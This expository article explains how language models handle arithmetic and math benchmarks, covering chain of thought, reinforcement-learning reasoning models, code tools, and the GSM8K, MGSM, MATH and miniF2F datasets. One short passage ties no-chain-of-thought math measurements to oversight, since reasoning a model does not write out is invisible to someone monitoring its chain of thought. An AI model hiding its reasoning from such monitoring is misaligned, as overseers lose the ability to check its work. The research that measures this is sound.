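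Multiplication kept failing at the final addition. In its written work, the network got the partial products right, including the zeros at the end, but it then had to add as many as nine of them in a single step, which was in effect another direct answer. The division result was also fragile. Accuracy was 0% on four-digit numbers, which the network had not seen in training, and it also fell to 0% when Kasliwal continued training without mixing in earlier material.

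A plain chain of thought has no way to check one step before the next begins. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says the same of scratchpads and adds that they become hard to use reliably as they grow. Writing out steps also doesn't help on every task. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that it recovered no accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which models already scored high without it.

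### Models that learn to check their work

In the account so far, one wrong step ruins everything after it. A person who notices that a total looks too small can go back, and a model can do the same if it has learned to. Suppose that a model catches four out of five of its wrong steps and redoes each of those once. The chance of a bad step then falls from 5% to

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.012.

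A five-step solution is now correct about 94% of the time instead of 77%, and a twenty-step solution 79% instead of 36%. The calculation assumes that the model never changes a correct step to a wrong one.

Textbooks print the finished solution and leave out the false starts, so imitating them teaches a model little about how to recover from false starts. Reasoning models learn this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI introduced the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but published few details of its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described its training method.

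The training needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests. DeepSeek's procedure has the model write several solutions to the same problem. If 4 out of 16 are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each solution's advantage is its distance from the average in standard deviations:

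right: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.7

wrong: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6

The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, limiting how much the model can change in one update. It repeats this over many problems.

The score depends only on the final answer, so a solution that corrects a mistake scores as well as a flawless one, while one that carries the mistake through scores nothing. The training therefore favours rechecking, even though nobody writes examples of it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, starting from a model with no fine-tuning, and found that its solutions grew longer during training and that it began pausing to reconsider and try another approach.

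R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a small number of long worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), that order has become common practice. The same paper cites evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics carries over to other subjects better than fine-tuning on solutions, though unevenly.

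This kind of training gives full marks to a lucky guess, so a right answer doesn't guarantee sound working. Long solutions are also slow and expensive to generate, and they have to fit within a token limit, which the open models in Mohsenvand's tests often hit.

### Mathematics without written steps

Models have also improved at answering directly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested this by making models answer mathematics questions with no chain of thought. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports the effect of adding meaningless text, such as a row of counting numbers, between the question and the answer. On a set of fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%, a difference far too large to be chance.

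Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that dots did not help LaMDA, and other tests found no gain in models released before 2024, but the newer models can evidently use the extra positions. The theory of Feng, Zhang and colleagues suggests a limit to this. The layers can compute part of the problem at each filler token, and later positions can read the results through attention. But the filler is fixed in advance, so it can't carry a result from one pass into the first layer of the next. The model can do more computation in parallel but gets no extra depth, which may be why the gain was only six points.

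Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, expresses a model's ability to do math without writing out steps as a length of time. The method follows one that the evaluator METR uses for longer tasks. It sorts problems by how long they take a person and finds the solving time at which the model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt measures this for safety reasons, because someone who supervises an AI system by reading its chain of thought can't see reasoning it doesn't write out.

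### Handing the calculation to a program

A model can also leave the arithmetic to software. When someone asks an assistant with a Python tool to multiply 48,213 by 90,671, the exchange goes like this:

1. Before the conversation starts, the assistant's software puts a description of the tool and its format into the prompt.
2. The model decides that the question calls for the tool and writes, token by token, a line such as `print(48213 * 90671)`.
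3. The software recognises the format, stops the model, runs the line in a Python interpreter and appends the output, 4371520923, to the text.
4. The model continues from the longer text and writes a reply that contains the number.

The language model never multiplies anything. Python stores whole numbers at any length and computes with them exactly, so the length of the numbers makes no practical difference to this step. (Its ordinary decimals are rounded, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out very slightly above 0.3.)

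The simplest version of the idea adds a calculator to a written solution. The researchers who made GSM8K did this in 2021, as the next section explains, and Wei and colleagues later did it to solutions their models had already written. Their program recomputed every equation and used the corrected results in later ones. PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%, and GPT-3's from 46.9% to 49.6%. The sorting of LaMDA's errors would lead one to expect such small gains.

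Weak models gained much more from the calculator on easier problems, where arithmetic was the main obstacle. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, went from 12.5% to 28.3% on SVAMP, a set of short word problems. In a few cases the calculator lowered scores slightly. PaLM 540B dropped from 73.9% to 72.6% on ASDiv, another set of word problems.

Late in 2022, two groups went further and had the model write the whole solution as a program. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey from that December, already groups such work together as reasoning framed as code generation. In Program-Aided Language Models, by Gao and colleagues, the worked examples in the prompt are short Python programs with comments that explain each line. For a problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, the model writes three lines:

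`blue = 2`

`white = blue / 2`

`total = blue + white`

The interpreter runs the code and returns 3. The model does not have to calculate any values itself, so it cannot introduce a wrong intermediate number between one line and the next.

Program of Thoughts, by Chen and colleagues, uses much the same method and adds a library that solves equations. If 2,000 dollars grows to 2,600 in three years, the interest rate *x* satisfies 2000(1 + *x*)³ = 2600. A model that writes out its working has to calculate a cube root itself, but with the library it only has to write the equation, and the software returns 0.091, or 9.1%.

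In both methods the prompt tells the model to write code. Toolformer, which Schick and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, taught a model to decide for itself when to use a tool. They had GPT-J insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, and then ran the calls. To decide which calls to keep, they used the ordinary training penalty, −log *p*, on the words that followed. Let L₊ be that penalty when the text includes the call and its result. Let L₋ be the lower of the penalties without the call and with the call but no result. They kept a call only if

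L₋ − L₊ ≥ τ,

where τ is a fixed threshold. In other words, a call survived if its result made the next words noticeably easier to predict. The sentence "18 of the 72 pupils, or 25%, were absent" is hard to predict at the 25, and the output of 18 / 72 makes it easy. Fine-tuning on the surviving calls taught the model where a calculator is worth using.

### What the tool leaves to the model

Today's assistants combine these ideas with long chains of thought, and a model may run several programs for one answer. It still has to interpret the question, choose to use the tool and report the result.

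Understanding the question is often the hard part. Running code makes the arithmetic exact, but the answer will still be wrong if the program is based on a misreading of the problem. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) faced this difficulty in *TinyGSM*, when they had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million word problems with Python solutions to train small models. They could discard programs that did not run, but they could not check whether the rest were right because no one knew the true answers.

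Models still make mistakes on the other two tasks, though both sound trivial. In the *AI-rithmetic* tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script, but some errors remained. In some cases the model answered without using the tool, and in others it miscopied the script's correct sum.

If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, a model copying a 100-digit number has to write 100 tokens in the right order. This is easier than adding, but the model can still lose its place, which is also what causes misalignment errors. A developer could prevent miscopying by having the software insert the interpreter's output directly into the reply. It is harder to prevent the model from skipping the tool, since a model that answers a sum directly gives no sign that it is less sure of the result.

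### Scores with and without tools

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what the model could use. On long sums, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well short of 100% without code and stayed near it with code, so whether it can add depends on the set-up. *TinyGSM* marks each GSM8K score it lists as text or code and gives the number of attempts, which varied widely. A few of its rows from 2023 show the problem.

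| Model | Form of solution | Attempts per question | GSM8K score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Text | 1 | 56.8 |
| Phi-GSM 1.3B | Code | 1 | 68.2 |
| Phi-GSM 1.3B with a verifier | Code | 48 | 81.5 |
| Gemini Ultra | Text | 32, most common answer | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | Code | 1 | 97.0 |

Phi-GSM, the small model that Liu and colleagues trained on their synthetic problems, beat a Llama 2 model more than fifty times its size, but it used an interpreter for its arithmetic and Llama 2 did not. The specialised training also helped, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The second Phi-GSM row adds a verifier, a model that estimates which of 48 attempts is most likely to be correct.

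The last two rows can't be compared directly. GPT-4 scored 2.6 points higher than Gemini Ultra, but it used an interpreter and made one attempt, while Gemini Ultra worked in text and took the most common of 32 answers. Under the same conditions, either model might have scored higher.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. Someone choosing an assistant for accounts needs the score with tools, because the assistant will have them. To find out whether a model has learned to add, a reader needs the score without tools, because Python would give the right answer even if the model could not add. The reader also needs to know whether the model could write out its steps.

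## GSM8K: grade school word problems

GSM8K, the source of the scores in the last table, is a set of school word problems with worked solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) to diagnose why language models failed at calculations with several steps. In round figures, it has 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, though Wei and colleagues count 1,319 in the test set. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Cobbe and colleagues expected a bright middle school student to be able to solve every one.

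Only the final number counts toward the score. A program picks it out of the model's text and compares it with the known answer, which is always a whole number. With 1,319 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about 2.7 points either way, and a score near 95% by about 1.2.

### The cookie problem

In one of the paper's examples, Beth bakes "4, 2 dozen batches" of cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. The question is how many cookies each person eats.

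4 × 2 = 8 dozen

8 × 12 = 96 cookies

96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each

The calculations are easy, but a model first has to interpret the problem and plan the steps. It has to read the clumsy phrase as four batches of two dozen, treat a dozen as 12, and ignore "in a week", which doesn't affect the answer. It also has to find the total and convert it to single cookies before dividing. A model that skips the conversion correctly calculates 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 but gets the wrong answer.

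The grading can't separate these abilities, because an answer of 0.5 from a forgotten conversion and an answer of 5 from a division error both score zero. Balter and colleagues criticize GSM8K for this, and it was one reason they tested bare multiplication problems instead.

A model can also get full marks with faulty reasoning. In an example from Wei and colleagues, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go for a swim and another third go to eat, and the task is to find how many are left. LaMDA 137B worked out that each of the two groups had 12 penguins and answered 12. It never subtracted the two groups from 36, which would also have given 12.

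### What earlier sets lacked

Researchers already had many word problems in 2021, but Cobbe and colleagues list flaws in the existing sets. The early ones were small. Dolphin18K had 18,000 problems but gave only equations or final answers. AQuA-RAT had 100,000, but many followed the same template, and nobody had checked the written solutions well. About 30% of the entries in MathQA, a cleaned-up part of AQuA-RAT, were still inconsistent. ASDiv was varied and well made, but it had only 2,300 problems, which took fewer steps on average than GSM8K's.

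Repeated templates let a program score well without understanding much. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) showed this in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* by deleting the question from each test problem and leaving only the story. The best program on MAWPS, a widely used problem set, scored 88.7% with the questions and 77.7% without them.

They also built a program that had no information about word order, and it scored 77.9% on MAWPS. Its answer usually depended on a single word. When John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses, the program correctly multiplied to find the total number of letters. When the total was given as 24 and the number of houses was the unknown, it multiplied again because of the word "every" and answered 72 instead of 8.

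Patel and colleagues responded with SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems for fourth grade or below that need no more than two operations. They created these from 100 existing problems by changing the question or the facts, reordering the story or adding an irrelevant number. The best program scored 43.8%. It solved 78.3% of the problems that mentioned two numbers, but only 25.4% of those that mentioned three.

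These programs were small networks trained on a few thousand problems, and large language models soon did much better. PaLM 540B reached 79.0% on SVAMP in 2022 when it wrote out its steps. SVAMP was useful because it tested whether a solver's answer depends on the question at all.

### How OpenAI collected the problems

Freelancers wrote the first thousand problems and solutions for GSM8K, and the data-labelling company Surge AI then organised the writing of the rest. The writers could use questions generated by GPT-3, change them or ignore them, so some of the wording in GSM8K probably comes from a language model. OpenAI told the writers not to reuse settings or templates, measured how similar each pair of problems was, and used the results to give them feedback.

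The writers explained their solutions in ordinary sentences, each in their own style. Cobbe and colleagues chose this format over equations alone because they thought it would be more generally useful and would show something about how a model reasons.

To check quality, Cobbe and colleagues had other workers solve every problem again, and repaired or discarded any on which the answers disagreed. In a second round on a smaller sample, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems, which they took as the share with serious errors or ambiguities. At that rate, about 22 of the 1,319 test problems would be faulty. Cobbe and colleagues warned that more might contain subtle errors, and researchers who re-examined the test set did find more, as a later section describes.

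### Fine-tuning GPT-3

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 3 billion to 175 billion parameters on the training problems and their written solutions, going through the problems 20 times. Each model then had one attempt at each test problem. Accuracy rose with model size and with the number of training problems, but so slowly that the researchers estimated it would take an enormous model to reach 80%, a forecast discussed in a later section.

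The 6-billion-parameter version scored 20.6%, and 5.2% when the researchers fine-tuned it to give only the final answer. This was early evidence that writing out the steps helps. It came three months before Wei and colleagues' work on chain-of-thought prompting.

They also trained the 6-billion-parameter model for up to 100 passes through the problems. Its score with a single attempt kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell sharply after the first few passes. The model had become overconfident, so its attempts covered fewer approaches.

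### The calculator

Even the largest model often made arithmetic mistakes, so Cobbe and colleagues gave every model a calculator by adding short notes to the training solutions. For example, where a solution said that Beth had baked 4 × 2 dozen cookies, a note in double angle brackets followed with `4*2=8`. A program and a fine-tuned language model, not the problem writers, inserted these notes and sometimes skipped lines that could have had one.

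During training, the notes were ordinary text that the model learned to imitate. During testing, whenever the model reached the equals sign in a note, the software calculated the expression in Python. It inserted the result instead of letting the model write its own, and the model then continued its solution.

The notes are part of the written steps, so a model that gives only the final answer cannot use the calculator. The fall from 20.6% to 5.2% therefore probably reflects the loss of both the calculator and the steps.

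A calculator doesn't help a model that has set up the wrong calculation. In one test problem, Bob spends $27,000 on books for 3 schools, at $500 per 100 books, and the question is how many books each school gets. Each school's share is $9,000 and a book costs $5, so the answer is 1,800. The paper prints four attempts, from models of two sizes with and without the verifier described below. All four correctly divided 27,000 by 500 to get 54, the number of 100-book lots, but three treated it as a number of books and one as the price of a book. That last model also miscopied the calculator's 54.0 as 5400 in the words that followed.

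The original calculator had small bugs that lowered most scores by less than one percentage point. A bigger problem when comparing results is that OpenAI's scores were obtained with a calculator, while the main scores that Wei and colleagues published the next year were not.

### Choosing among 100 attempts

Language models in 2021 could not go back and correct a bad step, so Cobbe and colleagues had the model attempt each problem many times and trained a second model, the verifier, to pick the best attempt.

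1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems for only two passes, while its attempts were still varied. They called this model the generator.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one right or wrong by its final number.
3. The verifier learned from these labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution was correct.
4. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

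The generator only has to be right occasionally, and the difficulty is in recognising a correct solution among its attempts. If it solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

With the full training set, a generator and a verifier with 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that made a single attempt. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size. But writing 100 solutions with the smaller model takes more than three times as much computation as writing one with the larger model, before counting the verifier.

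In its announcement, OpenAI reported that its system scored 55%, nearly twice the score of a fine-tuned GPT-3. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same problems. OpenAI doesn't say how many children took part, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

When there were few training problems, verifiers seemed to memorise the answers and gave no advantage. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose with the number of attempts up to 400 and then began to fall, probably because more attempts are more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a verifier may rely on fairly crude signs of a mistake instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

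The best verifiers scored a solution after every token, not just at the end. In one example, the solution gave the amount spent as $64 when the correct total was 64 + 16 + 8 = $88, and the verifier's score dropped at that point. But the labels came only from final answers, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models has the same weakness.

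### The same problems in ten other languages

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, which presents the same math problems in different languages. Professional translators translated the first 250 GSM8K test problems into ten languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, and left the numerals unchanged.

The results showed how much solving word problems depends on understanding the language they are written in. A later version of GPT-3 scored 53.6% on the English problems when it wrote out its steps. On the Telugu versions, with steps in Telugu, it scored 0.4%. When Google Translate first put the Telugu questions into English, the score rose to 42.8%. The arithmetic was the same, so the model's difficulty was mostly with Telugu. PaLM 540B did much better. Writing its steps in English, it solved more than 40% of the problems in every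 language, including Swahili, which made up only 0.005% of its training text.

By 2025 the best models scored so high that faults in the test had become a large part of the remaining gap. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. About ten points of that gap came from the grading program, which read a dot as a decimal point, so the French "2.000", meaning two thousand, became 2. Another 8.4 points came from faults in the questions, including translations that changed the mathematics. For example, one problem makes every second glass cheaper, but its German version made each additional glass cheaper.

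After the corrections, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored between 98% and 100% in every language. The correction method partly explains these scores. Peter and colleagues looked for faults mainly in questions that most strong models got wrong, and either had Gemini retranslate them or reworded the English until models could solve them. They reworded 22 of the 250 English questions. Still, the mistakes they describe are real, and fixing the number format alone removed more than half of the French gap.

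Verifiers also work across languages. In *Best-of-L* (2025), the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.0% on MGSM, excluding Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. A trained verifier raised this to 76.2% when it chose among answers in the same language, and to 84.0% when it could choose among answers in different languages.

### What a score says about arithmetic

The arithmetic in GSM8K is not difficult. Half of its numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8, according to earlier work cited in *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022). This helps explain why a calculator improved results so little in Wei and colleagues' tests, and why only 8% of LaMDA's wrong solutions failed on arithmetic alone.

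Calculation mistakes were also a minority in two other counts of errors. Wei and colleagues also read 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B and put 20 down to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other causes. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and the model multiplied 4 by 6 to get 24 pieces. The larger PaLM 540B converted the feet to inches and got 8. *Logic Contrastive Reasoning with Lightweight Large Language Model for Math Word Problems* (2024) sorted 42 mistakes by small models on GSM8K into 17 errors of logic, 14 of comprehension, 8 of calculation and 3 in writing equations. Both samples are small, and the line between misunderstanding and faulty logic is partly a matter of judgement.

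This holds only while the numbers stay small. Gao and colleagues made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. When Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, wrote its steps in words, its accuracy fell from 65.6% on the original questions to a little over 20% on the harder ones. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, its reasoning was almost the same as for the original question, so the main failure was in the arithmetic. When Codex wrote a program and Python did the calculating, its accuracy fell only from 72.0% to about 61%.

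The balance also changes when a model has to answer directly. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) splits GSM8K problems into setting up a calculation and carrying it out. It tests Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters on each part, with and without written steps. The table uses the paper's example of Weng, who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, and shows the average gain from written steps for the four largest models.

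| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer | Gain from written steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | The story | 10 | 62.8 |
| Calculation only | 12 × (50/60) | 10 | 58.7 |
| Set-up with numbers | The story | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 |
| Set-up with letters | The story, with *x* dollars and *y* minutes | *x* × (*y*/60) | 6.7 |

Without written steps, the models were better at setting up the calculation than at doing it. But Llama 3 8B set up only 45.7% of the problems correctly with letters, and the largest Qwen model 76.8%, so understanding was far from perfect. The comparison also favours setting up, because a model can spread an expression over several tokens but must produce the result almost at once.

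Llama 3 8B chooses the operation and then calculates the answer within a single forward pass. On simple one-step word problems, Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of operation reached the last token position around layers 13 and 14, the numbers reached it at layers 15 and 16, and the feed-forward network at layer 18 did most of the calculation. When they copied the model's activations from a subtraction problem into a problem that needed 5 + 3, the model answered 2 instead of 8.

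Cheng and colleagues conclude that written steps mainly help with calculation. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that most errors come from misunderstanding, because they read solutions in which the model had already written out its steps. Once the steps had made the calculations manageable, most of the remaining errors were misreadings.

A GSM8K score therefore mostly measures reading and planning when the model can write out its steps or use a calculator, and measures arithmetic much more when the model must answer directly. Neither version is a good test of long sums. The arithmetic task in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that researchers at many institutions had put together by 2022, tests calculation without a story. It uses sums, differences, products and quotients of numbers with up to five digits. It is similar to the ten tests in the GPT-3 paper,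 but adds division and longer products.

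## MATH: competition problems

A model can solve most GSM8K problems by reading carefully and doing the obvious arithmetic. Most problems in MATH, a benchmark released seven months earlier, also require the solver to find a method. The name stands for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics, where heuristics are general strategies for solving a problem, such as splitting it into cases.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from US high school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The sources include the AMC 10 and AMC 12, which are national contests, and the AIME, a harder exam for students who do well in those contests. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus.

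Each problem also has a level from 1 to 5, taken from Art of Problem Solving, a website for math competition students. The levels are relative to the subject, so an easy precalculus problem and an easy prealgebra problem are both level 1. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, and AIME questions are level 5. Every problem has a worked solution with the final answer in a box. Diagrams are written as text drawing commands, so a language model can read them.

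### Choosing what to count

In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones. How many different groups of two can he choose? The worked solution takes two cases. Tom can choose two yellow marbles, which is one group, or two different colours out of four, which gives (4 × 3) / 2 = 6 groups, so the answer is 7. Counting all pairs of the six marbles would give (6 × 5) / 2 = 15, which is too many because swapping one yellow marble for another doesn't make a new group.

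Both calculations are trivial. A solver who answers 15 has made no arithmetic mistake and has simply counted the wrong thing.

A good method can also make a hard calculation unnecessary. Another MATH problem asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + 2² + … + 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7. The sum has 31 digits, so computing it directly risks the carrying errors described earlier. But any three consecutive powers of 2 add up to a multiple of 7, as in 4 + 8 + 16 = 28. The 99 terms after the first two form 33 such groups, so the remainder is 1 + 2 = 3.

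Hendrycks and colleagues contrast problems like these with "plug-and-chug" exercises, in which the method is obvious and only the calculation remains. One exercise in an older DeepMind set is to divide 1,136,975,704 by −142,121,963, which gives −8. Hendrycks's team thought models could already do such exercises, at least when the numbers were not enormous.

### Grading the box

A program finds the box in the model's output and compares its contents with the known answer. The same answer can be written in many ways, so the program first normalises both. It ignores spaces and units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order. Formatting rules for the answers, such as giving probabilities as simplified fractions, remove most of the remaining variation.

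Grading programs can still mark some correct answers wrong. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) used algebra software to recognise equivalent answers such as 1/√3 and √3/3. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that the choice of grading program can matter a good deal. They graded answers to 500 MATH problems with two programs, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. A version of Qwen3-14B fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 10.8 points below the original model with one program and 0.8 points below it with the other.

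As in GSM8K, a right answer can come from faulty reasoning. In one test problem, *a* and *b* are positive numbers with *a* > *b* and *ab* = 8, and the task is to find the smallest value of (*a*² + *b*²)/(*a* − *b*). Since *a*² + *b*² = (*a* − *b*)² + 16, the expression equals

(*a* − *b*) + 16/(*a* − *b*),

which is smallest, at 8, when *a* − *b* = 4. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 predecessor to GPT-3, also boxed an 8. It got there through a string of false inequalities and never used the fact that *ab* = 8, but the grader would give it full marks.

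In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) suggest that MATH may have more of these lucky answers than other tasks.

### The first scores

Hendrycks and colleagues tested how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 could answer problems without writing out the steps. They trained the GPT-2 models on a large set of exercises, then fine-tuned them on MATH. They could not train GPT-3 on the exercises, so they either fine-tuned it on MATH alone or gave it a prompt containing eight problems with answers but no worked steps.

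| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | Exercises, then MATH | 5.4 |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | Exercises, then MATH | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | Exercises, then MATH | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Exercises, then MATH | 6.9 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | Eight examples in the prompt | 3.0 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | MATH only | 5.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Eight examples in the prompt | 5.2 |

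With 5,000 questions, chance can move a score in this range by about 0.6 points either way, so several of these differences mean little. The best model solved around 15% of level 1 problems and around 4% of level 5 problems. It was also badly overconfident, often giving its answers a probability close to 100%. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, its confidence was higher for the right one only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

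The exercise set, AMPS, holds more than 100,000 problems with worked solutions from the teaching website Khan Academy, and about 5 million that Hendrycks and colleagues generated with 100 scripts in the algebra program Mathematica. With AMPS training, the smallest GPT-2 did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had trained only on MATH. The paper reports that GPT-3 model's score as 5.2% in one place and 5.6% in another. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than their exercises; for instance, the GPT-2 models process numbers one digit at a time.

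Accuracy on MATH rose so little with model size that Hendrycks and colleagues thought it impractical to reach even 40% just by building bigger models. The next section discusses this forecast.

### When written steps made things worse

The best GPT-2 model scored 6.9% on MATH when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. In the GSM8K experiments later the same year, a model with 6 billion parameters scored about four times as high with written steps as without them.

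Hendrycks and colleagues suspected a snowball effect, in which one mistake in a solution throws off everything after it. Cobbe and colleagues described the same danger in GSM8K, but writing out the steps still helped there, probably in part because models got each step right more often than on MATH. A model that gets each step right only half the time completes a five-step solution correctly about 3% of the time, and a direct guess may do better.

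The two benchmarks differ in ways that would affect this rate. Each step in GSM8K is one of the four basic operations, and the models had a calculator to do the arithmetic. A step in MATH may be a change of variable or an inequality, and GPT-2 had no calculator. Its solutions were often on topic but contained logical mistakes. Even when a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters received the whole official solution except the final answer, it got only about 40% right. Some official solutions leave real work for the last line, but many do not.

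Model size probably mattered too, since only the larger models gained from written steps in the 2022 chain-of-thought tests on GSM8K. Results on MATH fit that pattern. When Lewkowycz and colleagues gave Google's PaLM models four worked solutions in the prompt, the version with 8 billion parameters scored 1.5% and the one with 540 billion scored 8.8%. Nobody ran the two 2021 experiments with the same model and tools, so the contribution of each factor is unknown.

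GPT-2 may have gained a little from seeing solutions in training, even when it then answered directly. It scored 6.9% after training on solutions and answers and 6.3% after training on answers alone, but a difference this small could be chance. Cobbe and colleagues thought MATH was too hard for measuring the progress of models at the time, and deliberately made GSM8K easier.

### Six people and twenty problems

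To see how people would do, Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students an hour to solve 20 randomly chosen test problems without a calculator.

| Participant | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8 |
| Ambivalent about mathematics | 13 |
| Likes mathematics | 14 |
| Likes mathematics | 15 |
| Perfect score on the AMC 10, several times at the US Olympiad | 18 |
| Three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 |

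The human scores are a very rough yardstick. All six people tested studied computer science, and four of them had helped write the paper. With 20 problems, a score of 40% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The problems also varied widely in difficulty. One asks which number other than 15 has a square of 225, and another asks for the smallest value of √(58 − 42*x*) + √(149 − 140√(1 − *x*²)).

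The gold medallist lost two marks on the 20 problems, both because of small arithmetic slips. The medallist had found a way to solve every problem.

A MATH score combines two abilities, finding a method and carrying it out without error. A long solution gives even a strong solver many chances to slip. The medallist could find the methods but made arithmetic errors, which doesn't fit the idea of mathematical ability as a single scale running from sums to competition problems. GPT-3 does fit that scale, since it added two-digit numbers perfectly and failed about 95% of MATH. With a calculator, the medallist would probably have scored 20 out of 20, but someone who could not see how to start would have gained much less.

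### Other tests of the same years

MMLU, a broad exam for language models, was already in use. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to nutrition. Five subjects are mathematical: elementary mathematics, high school mathematics, high school statistics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. A typical high school question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, and its answer choices include both 75 and the correct answer, 76.

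Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. In the original tests, the researchers took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D GPT-3 gave the highest probability, so the model never had to produce a number and could not write out any steps. GPT-3 scored 35.0% on college mathematics and 29.9% on elementary mathematics, which involves more calculation. Some subjects have only about 100 test questions, so a five-point gap could be chance. Still, the models generally did worst on subjects that involve calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could state the order of operations, with brackets first, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

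In miniF2F, a model has to write a proof that a computer can check, so faulty reasoning gets no credit. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) translated 488 problems into formal languages such as Lean and Metamath for *MiniF2F*, and split them equally into validation and test sets. Of the 244 problems in each set, 130 come from the algebra and number theory parts of MATH. Most of the others come from the AMC, the AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

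Zheng and colleagues first tested GPT-f, a GPT-3-style model with 700 million parameters that OpenAI had trained to write proofs. With eight attempts per problem, it proved 29.2% of the test set in Lean and 1.6% in Metamath. Zheng and colleagues think the gap is mainly due to Lean's powerful tactics, built-in procedures that fill in many small steps automatically.

One proof shows what GPT-f did and what it left to the tactics. To prove that if *a*² + *b*² = 2, then *ab* ≤ 1, GPT-f wrote a single line that called a tactic for inequalities and supplied it with three facts, including (*a* − *b*)² ≥ 0. That fact gives 2*ab* ≤ *a*² + *b*² = 2, and the tactic did the algebra. A simple search program with the same tactic but no way to supply such facts failed. GPT-f also failed in Metamath, where it had to write out every small step itself.

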